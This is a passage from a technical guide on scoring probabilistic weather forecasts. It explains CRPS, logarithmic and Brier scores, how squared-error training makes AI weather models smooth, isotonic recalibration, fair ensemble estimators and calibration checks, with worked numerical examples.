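For most comparisons of whole distributions, a sensible default is to compute paired differences in CRPS, and to report the logarithmic score as well wherever the forecasts have real densities. If the two scores rank the forecasts differently, the evaluator should look for the cause, which will often be a few outliers or a difference in spread. As with point forecasts, evaluators should say in advance which score they will use to choose between forecasts.

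| Purpose | Score | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the probability of one event, such as frost | Brier score | Hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01% |
| Judge probabilities very close to 0 or 1 | Logarithmic score | A single event that had probability zero makes the average infinite |
| Judge one quantile, such as a stock level | Quantile loss | Ignores the rest of the distribution |
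| Judge a stated range | Interval score | Ignores the shape inside the range |
| Compare whole distributions, including ensembles and rainfall with dry days | CRPS | Weak on shape; cases with a wide spread dominate the average |
| Find out whether forecasts have the right peaks and troughs | Logarithmic score, with the CRPS as a check | Needs a density and a fairly large ensemble; severe towards outliers |
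| Concentrate on high or low values | Threshold-weighted CRPS | The evaluator has to choose the weights before seeing the outcomes |

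## Why RMSE and correlation can rank forecasts differently from full-distribution scores

Forecasts with very different probabilities can have the same RMSE if they share a mean. Suppose next Tuesday's temperature follows the two-peak distribution $0.75\,N(-3,1)+0.25\,N(3,1)$, whose mean is −1.5 °C. One forecaster issues that distribution, another issues a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and a third issues only the number −1.5 °C. A fourth issues the true distribution shifted 1 °C warmer. Correlation is defined only for forecasts that vary, so suppose also that the whole distribution shifts from day to day, with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and that all four forecasters follow those shifts perfectly.

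| Forecast | RMSE of the mean (°C) | Correlation of the mean with outcomes | Expected CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 2.78 | 0.87 | 1.48 |
| Gaussian with the same mean and variance | 2.78 | 0.87 | 1.59 |
| The mean as a single number | 2.78 | 0.87 | 2.29 |
| True distribution, 1 °C too warm | 2.96 | 0.87 | 1.65 |

The single number has an expected CRPS 55% higher than the true distribution's, although both have the same RMSE. The single number also has a lower RMSE than the distribution that is 1 °C too warm, but its CRPS is much higher. Most users would prefer the distribution that is too warm. On a day with the original pattern, the chance of a thaw above 2 °C is 21%. The distribution that is too warm gives 24%, and the single number gives zero.

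Correlation misses even more than RMSE does. If a forecaster doubled every mean in this example and added 10 °C, the correlation would still be 0.87, but the RMSE would rise to 10.2 °C. Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, use in a proof the fact that correcting the forecast means with a straight-line formula leaves their correlation with the outcomes unchanged. Correlation therefore measures how good the means could become after such a correction, which is useful to someone who plans to make it but not to a road crew that receives the uncorrected forecast.

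### How squared error rewards smoothing

Suppose single forecasts and outcomes both vary around the long-term average with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their correlation is $r$. Before issuing each forecast, the forecaster multiplies its anomaly by a factor $a$. The mean squared error is then

$$\sigma^2(1 + a^2 - 2ar)$$

which is lowest at $a = r$. Unless the forecasts are perfect, the forecaster can therefore reduce the RMSE by making them vary less than the weather does.

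At long lead times $r$ falls to zero. A single forecast with realistic variability ($a = 1$) is then a sample of weather unrelated to the outcome, with a mean squared error of $2\sigma^2$. The mean of a large, perfect ensemble equals the long-term average ($a = 0$), with a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. The RMSE of the single forecast is therefore $\sqrt2$ times that of the ensemble mean, or 41% higher, even if both come from the same perfect model. The meteorologist C. E. Leith derived this factor in 1974.

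Smoothing also lowers the RMSE at shorter lead times. With $r = 0.5$, a realistic forecast has an RMSE of $\sigma$, the same as always forecasting the long-term average. Halving every anomaly lowers the RMSE to $0.87\sigma$, although it adds no information about the weather and leaves the correlation at 0.5. But the halved forecasts almost never contain extremes. If forecasts and observations are both Gaussian, cold that occurs on one day in 100 appears in about one in 600,000 of these forecasts.

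Smoothness is not a fault in an ensemble mean, because the members still contain the extremes, but it is a problem when each member is itself smooth. An AI model trained to minimise squared error learns to produce smooth forecasts because it learns to forecast the mean. Lang and Magnusson explain that smoothing makes ensemble members more alike, which reduces the spread and can make the probabilities unreliable.

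### Two AI models that swapped places

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, tested whether better single forecasts lead to better ensembles. They compared Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based model. Each produces one forecast per run, so the team had to build the ensembles themselves. Different ways of perturbing the starting states would have confused the comparison, so they used lagged ensembles, which group forecasts for the same moment that started at different times. This method is old and has nothing to tune.

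Each ensemble had nine members started 12 hours apart, with four before the nominal time, one at it, and four after. The method works on an archive of past forecasts, but nobody could use it to issue a live forecast because the later members use observations from the future. The test used forecasts started between January and October 2018, a period outside the training data of every model.

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had lower RMSE than the physics-based model in single forecasts, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. But all three models had nearly the same CRPS when their forecasts were combined into lagged ensembles. Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS at many lead times for the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere. GraphCast's ensemble also had less spread than the others relative to the error of its mean.

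Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that GraphCast's training was the cause. GraphCast forecasts in six-hour steps, each starting from the output of the last, and its developers trained it on the squared error accumulated over up to 12 steps, or three days. A model trained this way learns to leave out whatever it can't predict three days ahead. To test this idea, the team trained versions of another AI model, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, on one to eleven steps. With more steps, the RMSE of single forecasts fell substantially, while the CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean improved much less. The ratio of spread to error fell steadily, moving away from the roughly one-to-one ratio of the lagged ensemble built from ECMWF's model.

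This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of GraphCast with Pangu-Weather, because those two models differ in much more than their training steps. The CRPS still improved a little, so the experiment doesn't show that multi-step training made the forecasts worse overall. Some of that improvement may not be real, because for this experiment the team used a common estimate of the CRPS that favours ensembles with little spread.

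The paper goes too far in attributing any advantage in single-forecast RMSE at long lead times to an artificial reduction in variance. That would be true if the competing model were perfect, but physics-based models have errors, and an AI model can also achieve a lower RMSE by making fewer of them. A low RMSE alone doesn't show which is the cause. A simple precaution is to compare single forecasts only with single forecasts of similar variability, and ensemble means only with means of similarly sized ensembles.

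### What newer ensemble models do instead

Developers have since changed the training. Google DeepMind dropped GraphCast's multi-step training in its successor, GenCast, which starts each forecast step from random noise and gradually refines it into a possible state of the atmosphere. ECMWF trained *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), the research version of its current AI ensemble, on a form of the CRPS. Google DeepMind's later FGN, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and several other global models also train on the CRPS, according to *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* (2026).

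During this training, the model receives random noise and produces a small group of forecasts for the same moment, and the training program adjusts the model to lower the group's CRPS. Smoothing no longer improves the score, because distance between members lowers the CRPS, and that reduction is lost if all members move to the mean. In the temperature example, the expected CRPS is 1.48 °C for the true distribution and 2.29 °C for the single number. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* confirms that individual members don't have the smoothing found in ECMWF's single-forecast AI model.

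*U-Cast* (2026) saves computing time by training its model in two stages. The model first learns to make single forecasts with low absolute error, which equals the CRPS for a single forecast, and then trains on the CRPS of an ensemble.

The tie between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather is therefore evidence about a generation of models that forecasters are replacing. ECMWF stopped running its experimental AI models, including GraphCast, when it upgraded its AI ensemble in May 2026. When developers train on the CRPS, however, they usually compute it separately at each point of the map, and *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that the resulting ensemble can be accurate at every point while its members are inconsistent as whole maps.

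### Four forecasts with the same information

An evaluator who has only single forecasts can't compute a CRPS that reflects uncertainty, and any error measure will suit some forecasts better than others. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) show how arbitrary the ranking can be. They simulated 10,000 weather states $W$, spread evenly between 0 and 10. The outcome $Y$ has a right-skewed gamma distribution that moves upwards and widens as $W$ increases. One forecaster issues $W$ itself, and the others issue the mean, the median and the 0.9 quantile of $Y$ given $W$.

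All four numbers rise whenever $W$ rises, so any one of them determines the other three. The forecasts contain the same information but get different scores.

| Forecast issued | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Quantile loss, $\tau = 0.9$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 0.641 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 0.648 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 0.648 |
| 0.9 quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 0.647 |

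Each of the three error measures gives the best score to the summary it is consistent for. Correlation differs least between the forecasts, but it still varies slightly because only linear changes leave it unaffected, and these forecasts are nonlinear functions of each other.

The ranking changes again when the same four numbers are used to forecast $Y^2$. The 0.9 quantile then has the lowest RMSE, absolute error and quantile loss, simply because it is usually the largest of the four and $Y^2$ is much larger than $Y$.

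Gneiting and colleagues agree that announcing the error measure or forecast summary in advance is better in principle, but this can favour AI models over physics-based ones. Developers can train an AI model on the announced measure, whereas a physics-based model doesn't minimise any particular error.

### Turning single forecasts into distributions

Gneiting and colleagues propose converting every model's single-valued forecasts into probability distributions by the same method, then comparing the average CRPS, which they call the potential CRPS. The method, isotonic distributional regression, estimates the distributions from pairs of forecasts and outcomes. It assumes only that a higher forecast should never lead to a lower distribution.

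In an invented example, a model forecasts 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm of rain on four days, and the outcomes are 1, 5, 3 and 9 mm. The method uses each observed amount in turn as a threshold and marks each day 1 if the outcome was at or below it and 0 otherwise. The marks should never rise from the lowest forecast to the highest, because a higher forecast should make a low outcome less likely. Wherever they do rise, the method pools the neighbouring days and gives each one the average of their marks.

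| Outcome at or below | Forecast 2 mm | Forecast 4 mm | Forecast 6 mm | Forecast 8 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 mm | 1 | 0, pooled to 0.5 | 1, pooled to 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 mm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 mm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is now a CDF. Forecasts of 4 mm and 6 mm both become a 50% chance of 3 mm and a 50% chance of 5 mm. A forecast of 2 mm becomes a 100% chance of 1 mm, and a forecast of 8 mm becomes a 100% chance of 9 mm. The CRPS is 0.5 mm on each of the two pooled days and zero on the other two, so the potential CRPS, which is the mean over the four days, is 0.25 mm.

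In general, with $n$ days sorted by forecast and no ties, the fitted probability of an outcome at or below $z$ on day $j$ is

$$\hat F_j(z) = \min_{k \le j}\;\max_{l \ge j}\;\frac{1}{l-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{l}\mathbb{1}\{y_i \le z\}$$

Together, the fraction and the sum give the share of days $k$ to $l$ with an outcome at or below $z$. The minimum and maximum determine which block of days to pool. The resulting set of distributions has the lowest average CRPS on the data of any set that satisfies the ordering.

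The method uses only the order of the forecasts, so any change that preserves the order leaves the potential CRPS unchanged. A model that forecast 20, 40, 60 and 80 mm on the same four days would have an RMSE of 50 mm instead of 1.7 mm, but the same potential CRPS of 0.25 mm. In the simulation, all four forecasts have a potential CRPS of 3.52. The score is zero when the outcome never falls as the forecast rises. At worst, it equals the CRPS of forecasting the overall distribution of outcomes every day. That CRPS is half the average difference between two outcomes drawn at random, or 1.625 mm in the rainfall example.

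### GraphCast again, with a different result

Gneiting and colleagues computed the potential CRPS for two forecasts a day in 2020 from WeatherBench 2, a public forecast archive. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, all starting from the same ECMWF estimate of the atmosphere. GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for surface pressure, temperature and wind speed at every lead time from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally scored better than the physics-based model for pressure and wind but worse for temperature. Temperature scores ranged from about 0.2 °C at one day ahead to just under 1 °C at ten days.

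GraphCast leads clearly on this measure, although its lagged ensembles only tied with Pangu-Weather's. The studies used different years and mostly different variables, but the treatment of spread probably explains part of the difference in results. A lagged ensemble with too little spread gets a worse CRPS, whereas isotonic regression gives each forecast a new spread based on observed outcomes, so a model isn't penalized for having varied too little. If that is right, GraphCast's forecasts contained more information than Pangu-Weather's, but simple ensembles built from them were too narrow to show it.

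The potential CRPS can also reward smoothing. Scaling down every anomaly by the same factor doesn't affect the score, because the forecasts stay in the same order, but filtering out unpredictable detail changes the order and improves the score. Suppose everything is Gaussian and a perfect model's single runs have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes. The mean of a large ensemble from that model then has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. A perfectly recalibrated forecast with correlation $r$ has an expected CRPS of $\sigma\sqrt{(1-r^2)/\pi}$, which is $0.49\sigma$ for the single run and $0.40\sigma$ for the mean. An AI model that had learned to forecast the mean would therefore have an 18% lower potential CRPS than the perfect model's single run. The perfect model's full ensemble would also have a CRPS of $0.40\sigma$, the same as the AI model's recalibrated forecast.

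In practice, the single run indicates its ensemble's skill better than this calculation suggests. Gneiting and colleagues compared the potential CRPS of ECMWF's single forecast with the actual CRPS of its physics-based ensemble at each point on the map. The two were closely correlated and similar in size. The potential CRPS was somewhat too low at one day and too high at seven and ten days, when averaging over members and estimating the day's uncertainty matter most.

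### What the potential CRPS leaves out

A forecaster can't achieve the potential CRPS exactly, because the method fits the distributions to the same outcomes it then scores them against. In the rainfall example, four days of data don't justify treating a forecast of 8 mm as a guarantee of 9 mm. Gneiting and colleagues recommend evaluation sets of several hundred to a few thousand cases, and used about 730 at each location.

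The optimism affects the scores more than the rankings. Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions on 2018–2019 forecasts from Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physics-based model, then applied them to 2020. They used a version of the score that emphasizes high or low values, and the models' ranking mostly stayed the same.

Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, recalibrated African rainfall forecasts using only the mean of each ensemble, and scored them on years left out of the fitting. GraphCast came close to the much newer FGN ensemble, although FGN was significantly better at long lead times. Both AI models had a median advantage of about 5% over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Using only the mean discards any information in FGN's members about how uncertain a particular day is, or whether its distribution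 has two peaks. The comparison therefore tests how informative the means are, and FGN's own probabilities could be better or worse than its result suggests.

On new data, the fitted distributions also produce simple fractions too often, because every fitted probability is a share of a pooled block of days. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, found that the forecast CDF at the observed wind speed was close to values such as 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3 far more often than it should be. Smoothing the distributions removed most of this excess but introduced other calibration errors. It changed the average CRPS only from 0.4397 to 0.4395, so the flaw hardly matters for ranking models by CRPS.

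A more basic limit is that the score measures only potential skill. A forecast that is always 10 °C too warm gets full credit, which is reasonable if a weather service will correct it before publication, but not if the public sees it uncorrected. The score also evaluates one quantity at one place and time, so it can't detect when a model's maps are physically impossible.

### A monsoon forecast with good dates and poor probabilities

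Point and probability measures disagree in a benchmark of monsoon forecasts meant for farmers in India. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested how well six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted the date when continuous rain starts locally, which matters because a farmer who sows too early can lose the crop. The baseline forecast was the historical average date in each area.

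One of the AI models, FuXi-S2S, had a lower mean absolute error, fewer missed onsets and fewer false alarms than the historical baseline in forecasts up to 15 days ahead for central India. But its Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of its Brier score to the baseline's, was negative. Its probabilities were therefore worse overall than those from the historical record, even though it did better on the point measures.

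Overconfidence can produce such a result. Suppose an event happens half the time, and the baseline always gives it a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. A model that always gives 0% or 100% and is right 70% of the time does better than a coin toss, but its Brier score is 0.30, which is worse than the baseline's and gives a skill score of −0.2. Masiwal and colleagues found that the models were generally overconfident. They suggest that the members of the FuXi-S2S ensemble may have been too similar to each other.

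They also warn that the result may be a sampling artifact, because only three years of FuXi-S2S forecasts were available from outside its training period and each place has one monsoon onset a year. The model did better over 2004–2021, but those years overlap with its training data. A less dramatic finding in the same benchmark doesn't depend on one model. North and east of central India, the models generally had higher skill on point measures but lower skill on probabilities than in central India. An agency that used point measures to choose where to send probability forecasts could therefore start in the wrong regions.

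### When correlation is enough

In some settings, correlation determines how useful the probabilities can be. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relationship Between Probabilistic and Deterministic Skills in Dynamical Seasonal Climate*, studied forecasts of whether a season will be in the coldest, middle or warmest third on record. They split the skill of these forecasts into reliability and resolution. Reliability is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Resolution is how much the observed frequency varies with the forecast. If the event happens a third of the time whatever the forecast was, the resolution is zero.

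Their argument needs three assumptions. Each forecast distribution is Gaussian, all of them have the same variance, and the ensemble means and outcomes together follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Let $z$ be the ensemble mean in standard deviations from its average, $r$ its correlation with the outcomes, and $\Phi$ the standard Gaussian CDF. The chance of a season in the coldest third is then

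$$P(\text{cold}\mid z) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1/3) - rz}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

With $r = 0$ this is 1/3 for every $z$. As $r$ grows, the probability moves further from 1/3 in both directions. The resolution, in units of the Brier skill score, is the average squared distance from 1/3 divided by its largest possible value, $2/9$:

$$\frac{9}{2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[P(\text{cold}\mid z)-\tfrac13\right]^2dz$$

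This formula depends on the forecast only through $r$. For positive correlations, resolution increases with $r$, though not in proportion. Correlations of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give resolutions of about 0.05, 0.23 and 0.59. If forecasters recalibrate the probabilities to remove the reliability error, the Brier skill score equals the resolution. Ranking forecasts by correlation then gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score.

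Yang and colleagues checked the formula on 46 years of seasonal forecasts from five European models. At single locations the points scattered widely around the curve, as expected with 46 seasons per location. When they pooled all locations at the same latitude, resolution followed correlation closely and in the predicted shape. Reliability had no clear relationship with correlation, which makes sense because the probabilities also depend on the spread, and the correlation of the means contains no information about it. A high correlation is therefore evidence that good probabilities are achievable, but it doesn't show that the issued ones are good.

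In *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, Jewson argues that RMSE also captures everything about a forecast's skill in a special case, when errors are Gaussian and a regression on past forecasts has set the mean and a constant spread. He then used a year of ECMWF ensemble forecasts for London's Heathrow airport in 2002 to test whether a varying spread would help. Probabilities based on the ensemble mean alone were as good as those that also used the ensemble's spread, apparently because little of the day-to-day change in uncertainty was predictable.

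That result comes from one station, one year and an ensemble more than two decades old. All the models he compared used Gaussian distributions, so the test couldn't have detected any benefit from the ensemble's shape. A forecaster can repeat the test on current data by fitting two sets of probabilities to past forecasts, one from the ensemble mean alone and one from all the members, and comparing their CRPS on later outcomes. If using all the members doesn't improve the CRPS, RMSE and correlation are adequate for ranking recalibrated forecasts of that quantity. They are unlikely to be adequate where bimodal forecasts are common, as in winter temperatures near the edge of the sea ice.

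## Computing scores from a finite ensemble and checking calibration

The expected scores for the storm forecast assume that the evaluator knows the forecaster's whole distribution. Usually the evaluator has only the ensemble members, and the number of members affects the score.

### The CRPS of five members, by hand

Suppose five model runs give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 mm of rain, and 5 mm falls. The ordinary estimator of the CRPS treats these members as the complete forecast, with a probability of 20% each. For members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and outcome $y$, it is

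$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i-x_j|$$

The members are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 5 mm from the outcome, an average of 3 mm. The differences within the ten pairs of members add up to 40 mm. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it comes to 80 mm, and the ordinary CRPS is $3 - 80/50 = 1.4$ mm.

The fair estimator divides the double sum by $2M(M-1)$ instead of $2M^2$:

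$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|x_i-x_j|$$

This gives $3 - 80/40 = 1.0$ mm. The ordinary estimator averages the distance over 25 ordered pairs of members, including five that pair a member with itself at distance zero. This average is correct if the forecast consists of only five possible values. If the members are a sample from a continuous distribution, the zeros make the average distance too small, because two independent draws almost never coincide.

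Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, gives the expected ordinary CRPS of $M$ interchangeable members as

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y| - \frac{M-1}{2M}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

With infinitely many members the fraction becomes ½, so a finite ensemble's expected CRPS is higher by $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|/2M$. For a perfect forecast, this increase is $1/M$ of the best possible expected score. A perfect ensemble for the two-peak temperature forecast has an expected CRPS of 1.77 °C with five members, 1.63 °C with ten and 1.51 °C with fifty, compared with 1.48 °C for the full distribution. With ten members it would score worse than the full Gaussian with the same mean and variance, which scores 1.59 °C despite having the wrong shape.

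The extra penalty grows with the distance between members, so the ordinary estimator also gives better scores to ensembles that are too narrow. If the outcome is Gaussian and five members are drawn from a Gaussian with the right mean, the expected score is best when the members' distribution has a spread 31% below the true one. With fifty members, the best spread is only 4% too small.

Giving both forecasters the same number of members therefore doesn't make a comparison completely fair. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) compares a machine-generated ensemble of 90 members with a four-member dynamical ensemble by scoring many random four-member subsets of the larger one. This removes the direct advantage of a larger ensemble, but the remaining bias depends on each forecast's spread, so the paper also defines the fair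 CRPS as a check.

### When the fair estimator is the wrong one

A user who must decide from only five members doesn't benefit from the distribution they were drawn from. For this reason, the *Ensemble forecasts* page of the scoringrules software package recommends the ordinary estimator as the default. The fair estimator is better for a developer testing whether a new model is an improvement, because it estimates the score of an infinitely large ensemble. ECMWF has studied how well fair scores from only 2 to 8 members predict the change in CRPS at full operational size, which would let experiments use much less computation.

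The Brier score has a similar correction. *Super-resolving coarse-resolution weather forecasts with flow matching* (Delefosse, Charantonis and Béréziat, 2026) subtracts $p(1-p)/(M-1)$ from the score, where $p$ is the share of the $M$ members that predict the event. In the rainfall example, two of the five members exceed 3.5 mm, and so does the outcome. The ordinary Brier score is therefore $(0.4 - 1)^2 = 0.36$, and the fair one is $0.36 - 0.24/4 = 0.30$.

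Fair scores are fair only if the members are independent draws, given the starting information. Many correction methods break this condition by adjusting each member based on the others. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, gives a simple example with three members that need no correction. Tuning a linear adjustment to minimise the fair CRPS multiplies the members' distances from their mean by 2.4. The expected fair CRPS falls to 0.446, below the true distribution's score of 0.564, even though the adjusted ensemble is far too wide.

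Roberts found the same effect in ECMWF forecasts of weekly temperature. A neural network that let nine members exchange information made the spread about 20% larger than the error. Once each forecast's average bias was removed, the network's nine-member fair scores for weeks two to six looked better than those of the uncorrected forecasts. The same network seemed to make the forecasts worse when applied to 100 members. A version that processed each member separately gave consistent results with nine and 100 members.

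*WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on a global AI weather model, keeps the ordinary CRPS partly because the model's ensemble members aren't independent draws. It adds that the two estimators differ little at around 50 members.

The fair CRPS has another weakness as a training objective. If four of five members equal the outcome exactly, the score is zero whatever the fifth member's value, even 500 mm. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* describes an "almost fair" score that remedies this by mixing in a little of the ordinary CRPS.

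### Turning members into a density for the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score needs a density, so the evaluator has to choose how to estimate one from the members. Suppose 7 mm of rain had fallen in the five-member example, where no member lies between 4 and 10 mm. A kernel estimate with a width of 1 mm gives a logarithmic score of 6.3. Scott's rule sets the width at about 2.6 mm and gives 3.1, while a Gaussian with the members' mean and standard deviation gives 2.5. Because the same members can produce such different scores, a comparison between forecasters is meaningful only if the evaluator fixes the method beforehand, preferably after testing it on earlier forecasts. A narrow kernel preserves separate peaks but gives poor scores when the outcome falls between or beyond the members, while a wide one fills the troughs between peaks.

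Fitting a Gaussian avoids choosing a width, but a small ensemble gives poor estimates of the mean and variance. If the outcome and all the members come from the same Gaussian, the fitted forecast's expected logarithmic score exceeds the ideal by 0.56 with five members, 0.15 with ten and 0.02 with fifty. The excess with ten members is about the same as that of a Gaussian forecast with the correct mean but half the true variance. Siegert, Ferro and colleagues (2019) developed an adjusted score for this case in *The ensemble-adjusted Ignorance score for forecasts issued as Normal distributions*, and *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

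For kernel estimates, about 15 members is a rough minimum, judging by the ensemble size at which the logarithmic score began to outperform the CRPS in experiments by Bertossa and colleagues. They caution that the result depends on the distribution.

With fewer members, an evaluator can use the Dawid–Sebastiani score, $\ln\sigma^2 + (y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the ensemble's mean and variance. It is proper and needs no density, as Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen explain, but it does not account for the distribution's shape.

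### Calibration and sharpness

An average score shows which forecaster did better but not what was wrong with the forecasts. To find out, an evaluator examines calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, and sharpness, the concentration of the forecast distribution. Forecasts based on a place's long-term record are calibrated if the climate is stable, but they aren't sharp. The usual goal is the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

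The standard tool is the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome. In the two-peak temperature forecast, an outcome of −3 °C has a PIT of 0.375, because that share of the probability lies below it. If outcomes come from the forecast distributions, a tenth of the PIT values fall below 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so their histogram is flat. When the outcome is a single value to which the forecast gave positive probability, the CDF jumps there, and the evaluator draws the PIT uniformly at random from the range of the jump. If the forecast gave a 60% chance of no rain and the day stays dry, the PIT is a random number between 0 and 0.6.

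The rank histogram is the equivalent for an ensemble. The evaluator sorts the members and notes the outcome's position among them, breaking ties at random. With five members there are six positions, and in the rainfall example the 5 mm outcome takes the fifth. If the outcome behaves like one more member, all positions are equally likely. The outcome therefore falls outside the range of a perfect five-member ensemble a third of the time, and outside the range of a perfect fifty-member ensemble about 4% of the time.

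Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen illustrate the typical shapes with outcomes from a standard Gaussian. The percentages follow from the Gaussian CDF.

| Forecast | Shape of the PIT histogram | PIT below 0.1 | PIT above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flat | 10% | 10% |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | Slopes down to the right | 22% | 4% |
| Standard deviation 0.75 (too narrow) | U-shaped | 17% | 17% |
| Standard deviation 2 (too wide) | Dome | 0.5% | 0.5% |

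The histogram can also expose a wrong shape. If the temperature follows the two-peak distribution and the forecaster issues the matching Gaussian, only 1.4% of PIT values fall between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 20% for a calibrated forecast. But pooling different situations can hide errors that are obvious in each one. If the distribution is mirrored on half the days, so that the warm peak is the larger one, the pooled share in that range rises to 23%.

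A chi-square test can check whether a histogram departs from flatness by more than chance. With $n$ independent cases and $m_i$ outcomes in position $i$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{M+1}\frac{(m_i-f)^2}{f}, \qquad f = \frac{n}{M+1}$$

In a simulation with 1,000 Gaussian outcomes, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen could identify only the worst of five forecasters by eye, while the test rejected three. With a million outcomes, the test rejected every forecast except the true distribution, even a Gaussian with parameters estimated from 300 past values. A rejection in a large sample may therefore reflect an error too small to matter.

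### A flat histogram from a bad forecaster

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, use an older example called the unfocused forecaster to show that a flat histogram isn't enough. Each day the outcome is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean $\mu$ that itself varies from day to day as a standard Gaussian. The forecaster knows $\mu$ but tosses a coin, and issues either

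$$\tfrac12N(\mu,1)+\tfrac12N(\mu+1,1) \quad\text{or}\quad \tfrac12N(\mu,1)+\tfrac12N(\mu-1,1)$$

Half of the forecasts are too high and the other half are too low. For example, on a day with $\mu = 0$, the true chance of an outcome above 2 is 2.3%, but the forecaster gives either 9% or 1%.

The PIT histogram is nevertheless exactly flat. Let $a$ be the value of $y-\mu$ at which the CDF of the high forecast reaches $u$, so that $\tfrac12[\Phi(a)+\Phi(a-1)] = u$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian CDF. The low forecast is the same distribution moved down by 1, so it reaches $u$ at $a-1$. The chance of a PIT below $u$ is $\Phi(a)$ on days with a high forecast and $\Phi(a-1)$ on days with a low one. These average to $u$, as calibration requires.

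A proper score reveals the fault. The unfocused forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.632, about 12% worse than the 0.564 of someone who issues $N(\mu,1)$. Splitting the cases by forecast mean also reveals it. When the forecast mean is 1.5, the outcomes average only 1.18, because a forecast that is too high on an ordinary day is more common than one that is too low on an unusually high day. Separate histograms for each season, region and forecast level are therefore worthwhile, provided the evaluator groups cases by information available before the outcome.

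### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram applies this grouping to one event, such as rain above 10 mm. The evaluator groups forecasts with similar probabilities and plots how often the event happened in each group against the forecast probability. Points on the diagonal show reliable probabilities. A line flatter than the diagonal shows overconfidence, because the event happens too often after low probabilities and too rarely after high ones.

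In an invented record, a forecaster gives 10% on fifty days, when the event happens ten times, and 90% on another fifty, when it happens forty times. The points lie at 20% and 80%. The Brier score splits into three parts that match the diagram:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac1N\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar o_k)^2 - \frac1N\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2 + \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

Here $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts give the event probability $p_k$, the event occurs after those forecasts with frequency $\bar o_k$, and its overall frequency is $\bar o$. The reliability error is 0.01, the resolution is 0.09 and the uncertainty of the event is 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.17. Forecasting 20% and 80% instead of 10% and 90% would remove the reliability error and lower the score to 0.16.

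Small ensembles look overconfident in reliability diagrams even when their members are drawn from the true forecast distribution. If the true probability of an event varies evenly between 0 and 1 from day to day, the event happens on only 86% of the days when all members of a five-member ensemble predict it. With fifty members, the figure is 98%. Points based on few cases are also noisy. With ten forecasts of 80%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

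### Comparing the spread with the error

An evaluator can also test whether the ensemble's spread matches the typical error of its mean. Let $s_j^2$ be the variance of the $M$ members in case $j$, calculated with divisor $M$, and $e_j$ the error of their mean. For a reliable ensemble,

$$\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M-1}}\;\sqrt{\frac{\sum_j s_j^2}{\sum_j e_j^2}}$$

approaches 1 over many cases. A lower value means too little spread for the error. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, explain that the correction for $M$ is necessary because the mean of a few members is itself uncertain. They also warn about anomalies based on short records. With five years of past forecasts, the ratio can change by up to 12% in either direction depending on how the evaluator calculates the anomalies.

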